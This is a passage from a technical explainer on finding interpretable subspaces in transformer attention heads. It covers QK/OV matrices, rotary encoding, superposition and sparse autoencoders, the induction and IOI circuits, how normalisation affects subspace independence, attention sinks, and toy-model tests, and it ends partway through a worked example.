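# Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Transformer Attention Heads

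## How an attention head reads and writes information

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and updates those lists through a series of layers, the last of which predicts the next token. Much of the computation in a layer is done on each token separately, but attention heads move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

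An attention head uses only part of the information in a token's list of numbers. For example, a head that always attends to the preceding word needs the words' positions but not their meanings. An interpretable subspace is one such part, a small set of directions that carries one recognisable kind of information, such as position in the text or the identity of a name. Finding these subspaces is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to recover the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and activations.

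### One head, step by step

The residual stream at a token is a vector, with 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. It begins as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position, and each layer then reads it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated it as a communication channel, where what one layer writes stays unless a later layer subtracts it. They also pointed out that the 768 coordinates have no special standing, because rotating the whole space and every weight matrix to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual coordinate, such as coordinate 412, to mean anything. Researchers have to look for the directions in the space that carry any meaning.

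A head in GPT-2 small multiplies each residual stream vector $x$ by three matrices, each with 64 rows and 768 columns:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ stands for what token $i$ is looking for, the key $k_j$ for what token $j$ offers for matching, and the value $v_j$ for what token $j$ will pass on. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. (Models also divide it by a constant, here 8, which makes no difference to anything below.) The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, taken over token $i$ itself and the tokens before it:

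$$s_{ij} = q_i^T k_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Finally, the head averages the values using these weights. An output matrix $W_O$ expands the averaged 64 numbers back to 768, and the head adds the result to the residual stream of token $i$.

Substituting the definitions into each other removes the intermediate vectors:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K)\, x_j = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

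The QK matrix determines how any two tokens' vectors score against each other. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from an attended token and where in the residual stream it writes the copy. These matrix products are practical to work with because they avoid the 64 coordinates of a query, which are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves all scores unchanged.

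The QK and OV matrices are both 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that remain after multiplication by it, and a product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. $W_K$ maps 768 numbers to 64, so a token's vector can change along at least 704 independent directions without changing its key. Writing is equally limited, because everything the head adds is a weighted sum of the 64 columns of $W_O$. The bound applies to each operation separately, so queries, keys and values may each draw on a different 64 dimensions, and one head could in principle read from 192 of the 768.

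Most models rescale the residual stream vector to a standard length before a head reads it. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) argued in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that this rescaling lets information the head otherwise ignores alter the size of its queries and keys. This matters for formally defining when a subspace is independent of the rest and sufficient to determine the attention scores.

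### Subspaces, projection and the singular value decomposition

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. Projecting a vector onto a subspace gives the part of the vector that lies in that subspace. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the projection of $y$ is $(u \cdot y)\,u$, and the rest of $y$ is perpendicular to $u$.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and a head had this QK matrix:

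$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 \end{bmatrix} = 10 \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix} + 5 \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix}$$

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition (SVD). Each term pairs a direction on the query side with a direction on the key side, and the singular values, 10 and 5, give the strength of each pair. Suppose the attending token has the vector $x = (1, 1)$ and the attended token has the vector $y = (2, 1)$. The components of $x$ along the two query-side directions are both 1. The component of $y$ along $(0.6, 0.8)$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and its component along $(0.8, -0.6)$ is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$. The score is then $10 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 25$, the same as direct multiplication gives.

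If we delete the weaker term, the remaining matrix has rank 1, the score falls to 20, and moving $y$ any distance along $(0.8, -0.6)$ has no effect on the score. Real heads work the same way but have more terms. In GPT-2 small, the decomposition of a QK or OV matrix has at most 64 non-zero terms, each of rank 1 (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024, *Talking Heads*).

A QK subspace is a small set of such pairs, each with one direction in query space and one in key space, whose alignment raises the score. The SVD is one way to pick the pairs, but it ranks them by strength in the weights, and the strongest pair may not correspond to a recognisable concept.

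### Selecting a token and copying from it

The QK and OV matrices have separate functions, and a head may use quite different subspaces for them. For example, a head can select a token by its position and copy its spelling. Elhage and colleagues illustrated this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, store every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in computing where to attend.

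The separation between the QK and OV matrices has a drawback, which has been observed in one-layer models. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to make both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. This happens because the QK matrix relates "keep" to the current word and the OV matrix relates "keep" to the next word, but neither relates all three. The separation also makes "the name subspace of this head" an incomplete description. It might mean the directions the head matches on, on either the query or key side, the directions it copies from, or the directions it writes to.

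### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream, where a head can read it like any other content. Many newer models put it into the matching step instead, with a method that Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced under the name rotary position embedding. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of modern transformers. The model splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R$ for the rotation per token, the score becomes

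$$s_{ij} = (R^i q_i)^T (R^j k_j) = q_i^T R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

and position enters only through the distance $j - i$. In the usual setting the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000. Move a key three tokens along and the fastest pair has turned by 172 degrees, enough to reverse its contribution to the score, while the slowest has hardly moved.

So a head with rotary encoding has a separate QK matrix for each distance, $W_Q^T R^{\,j-i} W_K$, and its coordinate pairs are no longer arbitrary. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues examined Gemma 7B, where each head has 128 such pairs. Queries and keys were on average largest in the pairs that rotate slowly, which the researchers suspected carry meaning. A few heads relied on the pairs that rotate quickly and attended by position alone,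 for instance always to the previous token.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) formally define this contrast in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally on an input if shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. They proved that a head can do both only by spreading its attention evenly. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, symbolic heads tended to use slow rotations and positional heads moderately fast ones. The fastest rotations were associated with heads that scored high on both measures and so attended almost uniformly.

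### Features and superposition

Under one hypothesis, a model represents features, which are properties of the input such as "this is a first name", as directions. When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is active. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The hypothesis suits attention heads well because a matrix can pick out a direction in one step.

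A model may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so projecting onto one also picks up 31% of its neighbour. A network can tolerate this interference if the two features rarely occur together. They wrote that it was very unclear how far this geometry carries over to large models. If it does, a head's 64 dimensions limit how many independent directions it can read without limiting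 how many concepts those directions carry.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a small network turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of non-negative coefficients $c$ and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^T c, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

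ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second part of the loss penalizes large coefficients, so only a few are active at once. The rows of $M$ form a dictionary of candidate features. These features scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than the directions from older methods, though the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

A dictionary can reconstruct data well without being the right one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, one design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three failed despite reconstructing the data well, and one of them closely matched only 3 features. In a harder setting, the best design found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*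 (2026), a critical survey, also points out that features that work well in a classifier do not necessarily show what the original model computes.

### The induction circuit

Two small circuits, sets of heads that together carry out a task, appear often in work on subspaces. One of them, the induction circuit, repeats patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the circuit predicts "Potter", even if the pair never occurred in training. Menary and colleagues described this circuit using four subspaces, which hold a token's position, its identity, the previous token's identity, and a predicted continuation.

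| Token | Position | Own identity | Previous token | Predicted continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | 5 | Harry | (some word) | |
| Potter | 6 | Potter | Harry | |
| Harry | 20 | Harry | (some word) | Potter |

A previous-token head in an early layer fills the fourth column. It uses position alone to select the token one place back and copies that token's identity forward, so "Potter" carries the information that "Harry" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harry" compares that token's identity with the previous-token information at earlier tokens. It finds a match at "Potter" and copies that token's identity into the last column. Both heads can match using only part of the vector.

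Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in two-layer attention-only models but found no induction heads in one-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the model's score for it. The paper's evidence that these heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its context was causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) added some causal evidence at an intermediate size. It reports that, on an artificial sequence task, silencing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse,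 though still better than chance. Silencing as many randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

### The IOI task and activation patching

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits, the raw scores a model gives to candidate next tokens.

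Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads responsible. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores a head's output, then runs it on a second prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own. If the prediction changes, the head matters for whatever differs between the prompts. They took their replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and refined the method to alter a head's effect only along chosen paths. To knock out a head entirely, they replaced its output with its average over such sentences rather than with zero, because later layers may depend on the average. This kind of patching tests a head as a unit, so it cannot show which of the head's 64 dimensions caused the change. That requires subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace.

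They identified 26 heads. The core of the circuit has three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred, and where.
2. Inhibition heads, at the last token, attend to the second "John" and bring that signal forward. It enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers their attention to "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

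The copying is visible in the weights. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through a name mover's OV matrix and on to the output, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The inhibition heads' output is more interesting for the study of subspaces because it has two components: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Both had an effect, but the effect of position was larger.

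This account of the circuit is incomplete. Knocking out every name mover reduced the margin between the names by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 logits. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) adopted it partly because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways.

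### Why an attention map is not an explanation

An attention map displays the weights $a_{ij}$, which show where a head attended but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and then breaks off after a second "Aunt". It predicts "Sally", and tracing this prediction back leads to the earlier "Sally" token. The trace doesn't explain why the model attended to that token rather than another.

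Part of the trouble is that a score is a single number summed over many pairs of directions. In the two-dimensional example above, the token $(2, 1)$ scored 25, mostly through the stronger pair. A token with the vector $(4, -3)$ also scores 25, but entirely through the weaker pair, so the two would look identical on a map. The map also doesn't show where the matched information came from. The induction head attends to "Potter" because an earlier head wrote information about "Harry" at that position, which can't be seen from the word "Potter" itself.

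A head can also give a token a large weight while moving little information from it. Elhage and colleagues noted that when there is no match, heads often attend to a default token, such as the first in the text, whose value vector is small. A token can also gain weight without any change in its own score, because the softmax makes the weights sum to one. In the IOI task, the inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", which increases their attention to "Mary".

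## Theory: when a subspace is independent and sufficient to select a token

A head attends by position if nothing else in the tokens' vectors affects its attention scores and position alone is enough to compute them. Menary and colleagues use both conditions to define a semantic subspace, a part of the residual stream with its own parameters, such as a token's position. The subspace is independent of everything else in the vector, and a head could compute its attention scores from it alone. Subspaces are separable if heads working in parallel can each rely on a different one.

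Here, "could" means that the information is laid out so that some pair of query and key matrices can read one part without the others, whether or not a trained head has learned them. The parameters also need not be recognisable to a person, so a semantic subspace is not always interpretable.

### Senses of independence and sufficiency

Two subspaces are linearly independent if the only vector they share is zero. A linear map can then isolate the component in either one, even if they are not at right angles. Suppose a model writes position as a multiple $a$ of the direction $(1, 0)$ and identity as a multiple $b$ of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is 53 degrees away. The token's vector is $(a + 0.6b,\; 0.8b)$. Projecting it onto the position direction gives $a + 0.6b$, which mixes position with identity. But a head that takes the dot product with $(1, -0.75)$ gets $a + 0.6b - 0.6b = a$, which is position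 alone. So the direction a model writes along can differ from the direction a head reads along, and a researcher who projects onto the first may find a mixture even when the head reads only position.

Orthogonality is stricter. Every vector in one subspace is perpendicular to every vector in the other, and ordinary projection separates them cleanly.

Statistical independence is a property of the data. In English text, the first token usually has a capital letter, so position and spelling are correlated even if a model stores them in orthogonal subspaces. The proofs below assume that the two kinds of information can occur in any combination, which is close to statistical independence.

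Two parts of a vector are causally independent if changing one does not change the effect of the other. The direct test is to swap or remove one part of an activation and check whether the other part's effect changes. Orthogonal subspaces can fail this test if a later nonlinear step, such as normalisation, combines them.

Sufficiency also comes in degrees. Adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a subspace can determine the weights without determining the scores. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, only which token scores highest matters. Determining the scores is not enough to determine the head's output, which also depends on the values. Because backup heads can replace the name movers in the IOI task, a subspace could fully determine a name mover's attention and still have little effect on the model's answer.

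### Without normalisation

Take a head that reads the residual stream directly. Split the attending token's vector $x$ into a part $x_A$ that head A should use, a part $x_B$ that head B should use, and a remainder. Head A's score for a token with vector $y$ is then a sum:

$$s = x_A^T W_{QK}\, y + x_B^T W_{QK}\, y + x_{\text{rest}}^T W_{QK}\, y$$

The score depends on $x_A$ alone only if the other two terms are zero, so head A's QK matrix must map every direction that makes up $x_B$ to zero. If $x_A$ were built from those same directions, the matrix would map it to zero too, so $x_A$ and $x_B$ must be linearly independent.

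Linear independence is also enough, because whenever it holds, some matrix $P$ turns $x$ into $x_A$, and head A can use $P$ to compute its query. The same reasoning applies to $y$ on the key side.

Exact separation requires linearly independent directions, and a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 of them. Features in superposition exceed that limit, so linear maps cannot isolate every feature. Small models learn nearly orthogonal directions in training, but these give a head only approximate independence.

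### Normalisation before the head

The rescaling that most models apply before a head reads the residual stream is known as Pre-Norm. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by constants. Leaving the constants out, the score becomes

$$s = \frac{x^T W_{QK}\, y}{|x|\,|y|}$$

The numerator can still ignore everything outside the chosen subspace. The lengths in the denominator cannot. Setting the remainder aside,

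$$|x|^2 = |x_A|^2 + |x_B|^2 + 2\, x_A \cdot x_B$$

For head A, this must stay the same when $x_B$ changes, and for head B, it must stay the same when $x_A$ changes. If the two parts can occur in any combination, each term on the right has to be constant. Each part then has a fixed length, so it lies on a sphere. The parts must also be orthogonal, because a constant nonzero dot product would make the value of one depend on the value of the other. This holds up to fixed offsets that every token shares and that carry no information. Menary and colleagues conclude that under Pre-Norm, semantic subspaces must be orthogonal spheres, and that any deviation multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on irrelevant content.

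Restricting the vectors in each subspace to a sphere removes one degree of freedom from that subspace. In a one-dimensional subspace, only two points have a given length, so it can hold a yes-or-no feature but not a quantity. Five dimensions have room for a sphere in three dimensions and a circle in the other two, but not for two spheres that each need three dimensions. Some natural encodings have fixed length, such as a position stored as the sine and cosine of an angle, because the squares always add up to 1.

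As an example of the condition failing, suppose a head scores tokens by their components along a single position direction. Token A's component is 1.0 and token B's is 0.8, so the head should select A. Each token also has content orthogonal to that direction.

| Token | Position part | Length of other content | Total length | Position part after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.236 | 0.447 |
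| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.848 |

B now wins by almost two to one, although neither position has changed. If both tokens had other content of length 2, A would win again, by 0.447 to 0.371.

### Normalisation after the query, key and value maps

Menary and colleagues compare Pre-Norm with a design they call QKV-Norm, which normalises the query, key and value after the head's own matrices have produced them:

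$$s = \frac{(W_Q x)^T (W_K y)}{|W_Q x|\,|W_K y|}$$

If $W_K$ keeps only position, then $W_K y$ contains nothing but position, and its length depends on nothing else. Linear independence is enough again.

Normalisation prevents the head from using the key's length as information. With a single position direction, keys of 1.0 and 0.8 both normalise to 1, and the two tokens tie. Position therefore has to be encoded as an angle. If token A's key is $(1, 0)$ and token B's is $(0.8, 0.6)$, a query of $(1, 0)$ gives them scores of 1.0 and 0.8 whatever else the tokens contain. A head that reads two kinds of information at once will still mix them through the length of its key, so they count as one subspace for that head.

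### Query length and key length

The Pre-Norm result demands that a subspace fix the scores exactly, which is more than a head needs in order to select a token. Any score is the product of two lengths and the cosine of an angle:

$$s_{ij} = |q_i|\,|k_j| \cos\theta_{ij}$$

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao et al., 2026) describes how query length and key length affect attention differently. A query's length multiplies all of that query's scores, so it changes how sharply the head attends but never the ranking of the tokens. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, and doubling the query's length changes the scores to 4 and 2 and the weights to 88% and 12%. A key's length multiplies only the scores of its own token, so it can change the ranking. With the original query, making the second key more than twice as long would give the second token the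 larger weight.

Irrelevant content in the query can therefore make a head's attention more or less concentrated, while irrelevant content in the keys can make the head attend to the wrong token.

### Circuit collapse

A head that concentrates on one token might seem safe from small disturbances. The sensitivity of a softmax weight $a$ to its own score is $a(1 - a)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is one half but only about 0.01 when it is 99%. Small changes to queries and keys barely affect such a head. (A change to the selected token's value does pass straight through to the output.)

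But this protection ends abruptly if the ranking changes. Menary and colleagues call the result circuit collapse: a head with nearly all its weight on one token switches to another because of noise. Let $s_*$ be the winning score and $s_t$ a rival's, and let $\kappa_q$, $\kappa_*$ and $\kappa_t$ be small relative changes in the lengths of the query and the two keys. The head switches when

$$s_*\,(1 + \kappa_q + \kappa_*) < s_t\,(1 + \kappa_q + \kappa_t)$$

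Suppose two keys have scores of 10 and 9.5. If the first key becomes 3% shorter and the second 3% longer, the scores become 9.7 and 9.785, so the second key now scores higher. With changes of 2%, the scores would be 9.8 and 9.69, and the first key would still score higher. Changing only the query's length can never switch the order, because it scales both scores by the same factor.

With scores of 10 and 9.5, the head was splitting its attention 62% to 38%, so little is lost. Multiplying the query by ten gives scores of 100 and 95, which puts 99.3% of the weight on the winner. The same 3% changes now give 97 and 97.85, and the original winner's share drops to 30%. Sharper attention doesn't protect a head, because the condition depends on the ratio of the scores. Keys that point in clearly different directions help. If the keys have similar lengths and the winning key lines up with the query,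 a 6% difference between the two key changes is enough for a rival within about 20 degrees of the winning key to overtake it.

### Experiments on addition

To find out how much this matters in practice, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers on sums such as 453+16+17−(−846), written one character at a time. The main model had 10 layers with 12 heads each and was given problems with three, four or six numbers.

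The theory predicts that a Pre-Norm model will keep the vectors its heads attend to at similar lengths. To test this, each vector's length was compared with the median for its head and weighted by the attention the vector received. The start-of-sequence token, which was often an outlier, was excluded. In the Pre-Norm model, 90% of the lengths were within 20% of the median. In two variants of that model, 90% were within roughly 30%. Lengths varied more in QKV-Norm models, though in one variant the difference was small. These results fit the prediction but provide little direct evidence about interference, since some of the variation in length may come from information the head is meant to use.

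They then added random noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values in the trained Pre-Norm model. Noise of 1% in every layer cut accuracy by at least 10%. Most of the damage from noise in queries and keys came through heads with spread-out attention, while heads with over 95% of their weight on one token were stable at 1% noise. That agrees with the theory, although spread-out heads may simply matter more to the model. Collapse, in which a concentrated attention pattern switches to another token, took more noise. It affected 1% of concentrated patterns at 11% noise in the main model, and at 7.5% and 5.5% in the two variants. When only switches to another concentrated pattern were counted, the main model reached the 1% rate at 17% noise.

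Menary and colleagues simulated all of this interference and did not observe one subspace disturbing another in a trained model. They note that real interference could be correlated across heads and layers in ways their noise was not.

The design with the looser requirement did not produce the better model either:

| Test problems | Pre-Norm accuracy | QKV-Norm accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three, four or six numbers, as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
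| Five numbers | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Seven to nine numbers | 66.7% | 46.8% |

The QKV-Norm model also used concentrated attention much less. Making subspaces easier to separate does not guarantee that a model will learn to use them to select tokens.

### Query-key normalisation in current models

Many recent models use query-key normalisation, or QK-Norm, which applies RMSNorm to queries and keys but, unlike QKV-Norm, not to values. Developers use it for a different reason, to stop attention scores from growing out of control in training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared model code and found that QK-Norm is the main difference between the attention code of Qwen3 and that of Llama, with two lines added and two changed. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 also use it. Among 2026 models, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it for Gemma 4 12B, MiniMax M3, Thinking Machines' Inkling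 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

Not all models use QK-Norm. Raschka reports that Cohere's developers dropped it from their Tiny Aya model because it could interact badly with long contexts, and *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) confirms that it can limit long-context performance. The Kimi team instead used QK-Clip, which scales down the query and key weights when the largest score passes a threshold (Han, Zhao and colleagues, *QK-Normed MLA*, 2026). QK-Clip shrinks every token's key by the same factor, so it preserves the relative differences between tokens.

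Models such as Qwen3 keep the normalisation before the head and add QK-Norm after it. Leaving out constants, the normalised key and the value of a token with vector $y$ are

$$\hat{k} = \frac{W_K\, y / |y|}{\big|W_K\, y / |y|\big|} = \frac{W_K\, y}{|W_K\, y|}, \qquad v = \frac{W_V\, y}{|y|}$$

The shared factor $|y|$ cancels in the key and the query but stays in the value. Suppose two tokens carry the same name with length 1, along with unrelated perpendicular content of length 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A head can select either token without interference, but it will copy the name with strength 0.447 from the first and 0.894 from the second. OLMo 2 avoids this by moving the earlier normalisation from the input of each block to the output, so its values never contain the factor.

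The cancellation is exact apart from a tiny constant that RMSNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero. RMSNorm also has learned weights, but these are the same for every token, and Han and colleagues show that they can be folded into the model's other matrices. The only remaining quantity for each key is its length before normalisation. A fixed QK matrix therefore still describes the matching if we divide the result by the lengths of the query and key.

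Whether heads become separable also depends on which heads are normalised together. Some models compute one normalisation factor per head, and others compute one across all the heads in a layer (*SwiftQK*, 2026). Qwen3 normalises each head separately, and a comment in its code, which Mukherjee reproduces, contrasts this with OLMo. With one factor for the whole layer, the length of each head's key affects the scores of every other head. Linear independence is then not enough to separate the heads, because information that only head B reads can still rescale head A's keys.

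Models use variation in key length, which the theory treats as a nuisance. Tao and colleagues shuffled the key lengths among tokens from different texts in models with 190 million parameters, without changing the keys' directions. This raised the prediction loss by 0.188 in a model with standard attention but by only 0.00012 in one with QK-Norm, as expected if the lengths no longer carry information. Losing this signal did not make the models worse overall. At 190 million parameters, validation loss was 4.10 with QK-Norm and 4.19 with standard attention. At 7 billion, the two were nearly equal, at 2.90 and 2.89.

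### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are a common case in which a model seems to use the shared factor. They are the default tokens that heads attend to when nothing matches, such as the first token in the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) traces how sinks arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write very large values into a few coordinates of the first token's vector, and this happens for more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary when they are placed first. Normalisation then divides the whole vector by a length that those few coordinates dominate. If they have a combined length of 1,000 and everything else has length 10, everything else shrinks to about 1% of the normalised vector's length.

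Vectors that began quite differently become nearly identical and retain almost nothing of the token's own identity. Their keys can vary only along the few directions that the large coordinates feed into. Sun and colleagues found that these keys typically occupy just one or two dimensions, in heads that commonly have 128. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of other tokens, so those tokens attend to the first token by default. A subspace of one or two dimensions can therefore largely determine where a head attends without carrying any information about the text. Anyone searching for the directions that separate attended tokens from ignored ones could easily find this subspace and mistake it for a concept.

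Part of the evidence that queries align with the sink key is a two-dimensional plot of one sink head and one ordinary head, which is weak support. Training experiments better support the idea that a head needs enough dimensions to separate sink keys from the rest. In 7-billion-parameter models, widening each head from 8 to 128 dimensions raised Sun and colleagues' measure of sinks from 4.1% to 46.0%. Wider heads also add capacity, so Sun and colleagues repeated the test with the total number of attention dimensions fixed, and the measure still rose from 11.0% to 46.0%.

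Sinks can also form without enormous activations. Another variant normalised the output of each block and, on the input side, only the queries and keys. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but the sink measure fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%. The collapse to one or two dimensions therefore explains sinks in ordinary Pre-Norm models, but these other models must produce them in some other way.

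## Toy models in which the true subspaces are known

Toy models let researchers check whether a method finds the true features, which they cannot do in a trained language model because nobody knows what its true features are. Researchers either build chosen features into artificial inputs or train a network small enough that its feature directions are visible in its weights. They then run the method and compare the directions it returns with the true ones.

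Researchers can also use known features to check the scores they rely on when the true features are unknown. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and compared standard quality scores with how well each SAE recovered those directions. One score measures how much removing selected SAE features reduces a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation. When many features were removed at once, this score was negatively correlated with true recovery. Researchers using that setting on a real model could have preferred the worse SAEs without noticing.

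Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that an SAE that fails on data built to fit its assumptions has little chance of working on a real language model. Success on a toy model is less informative, because the SAE may still fail on a real model, where those assumptions may not hold.

In 2026, two groups used toy attention heads to test methods for finding QK subspaces. One method takes the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix. The other compares a query with keys that match it in one respect and keys that don't.

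### Training the features and the head together

The SVD of a QK matrix always returns orthogonal directions, whether or not they mean anything, but several groups had found that the singular vectors of trained heads often matched recognisable features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tried to explain why in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*.

They took the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and added an attention head. Each feature has a strength $c_i$, which is zero if the feature is absent and a random number between 0 and 1 if it is present. The network adds up the features' directions $f_i$, the columns of a matrix $F$, and then tries to recover the strengths:

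$$x = \sum_i c_i f_i, \qquad \hat{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(F^T x + b)$$

The head computes a score $x^T W_{QK}\, y$ for two such vectors. The researchers set target attention weights by choosing which pairs of features should attract attention and how strongly. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the mismatch between the head's attention weights and these targets. The network therefore learns its feature directions and QK matrix together, and both can be inspected afterwards.

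The first test had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without the head, the features settled into 10 opposite pairs, one pair per dimension. This arrangement is isotropic, meaning the features are spread equally in all directions. Franco and colleagues then trained the head to attend when feature A was in the attending token and feature B was in the attended token. The resulting QK matrix had one large singular value, whose query-side singular vector lined up with A and whose key-side singular vector lined up with B.

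The features had also moved, with A and B now orthogonal to all the others and the other 18 sharing eight dimensions. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which penalises overlap between features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same loss without the head produces opposite pairs. The head probably changes the result because its score has no ReLU. During reconstruction, ReLU removes the negative signal a feature receives from its opposite. In the head's score, the presence of a feature opposite to A would cancel A's contribution.

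They also prove a narrower result about orthogonality. They fix the head's weights, assume one pair of features is already aligned, and add an explicit penalty on overlap. The key-side feature of a second pair then becomes orthogonal to the first pair's key-side feature, provided some orthogonal arrangement also gives the lowest possible attention loss.

### The alignment theorem

For the main theorem, Franco and colleagues hold the features fixed and work out which QK matrix minimises the attention loss. Let $f_1, \dots, f_N$ be the features of attending tokens and $g_1, \dots, g_N$ those of attended tokens, all of length 1. The head should attend when $f_1$ is in the attending token and $g_1$ in the attended one. With $\alpha$ setting the overall strength, the best matrix is

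$$W_{QK}^{*} = \alpha\,(\Sigma_f^{-1} f_1)(\Sigma_g^{-1} g_1)^T, \qquad \Sigma_f = \sum_i f_i f_i^T, \quad \Sigma_g = \sum_i g_i g_i^T$$

This matrix has rank 1, and its singular vectors point along $\Sigma_f^{-1} f_1$ and $\Sigma_g^{-1} g_1$. Franco and colleagues call these covariance-whitened features. Multiplying by $\Sigma_f^{-1}$ shrinks the directions that many features share and stretches those that few share.

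The earlier example of position and identity shows the effect. Position lies along $(1, 0)$ and identity along $(0.6, 0.8)$, so

$$\Sigma_f = \begin{bmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_f^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{bmatrix}$$

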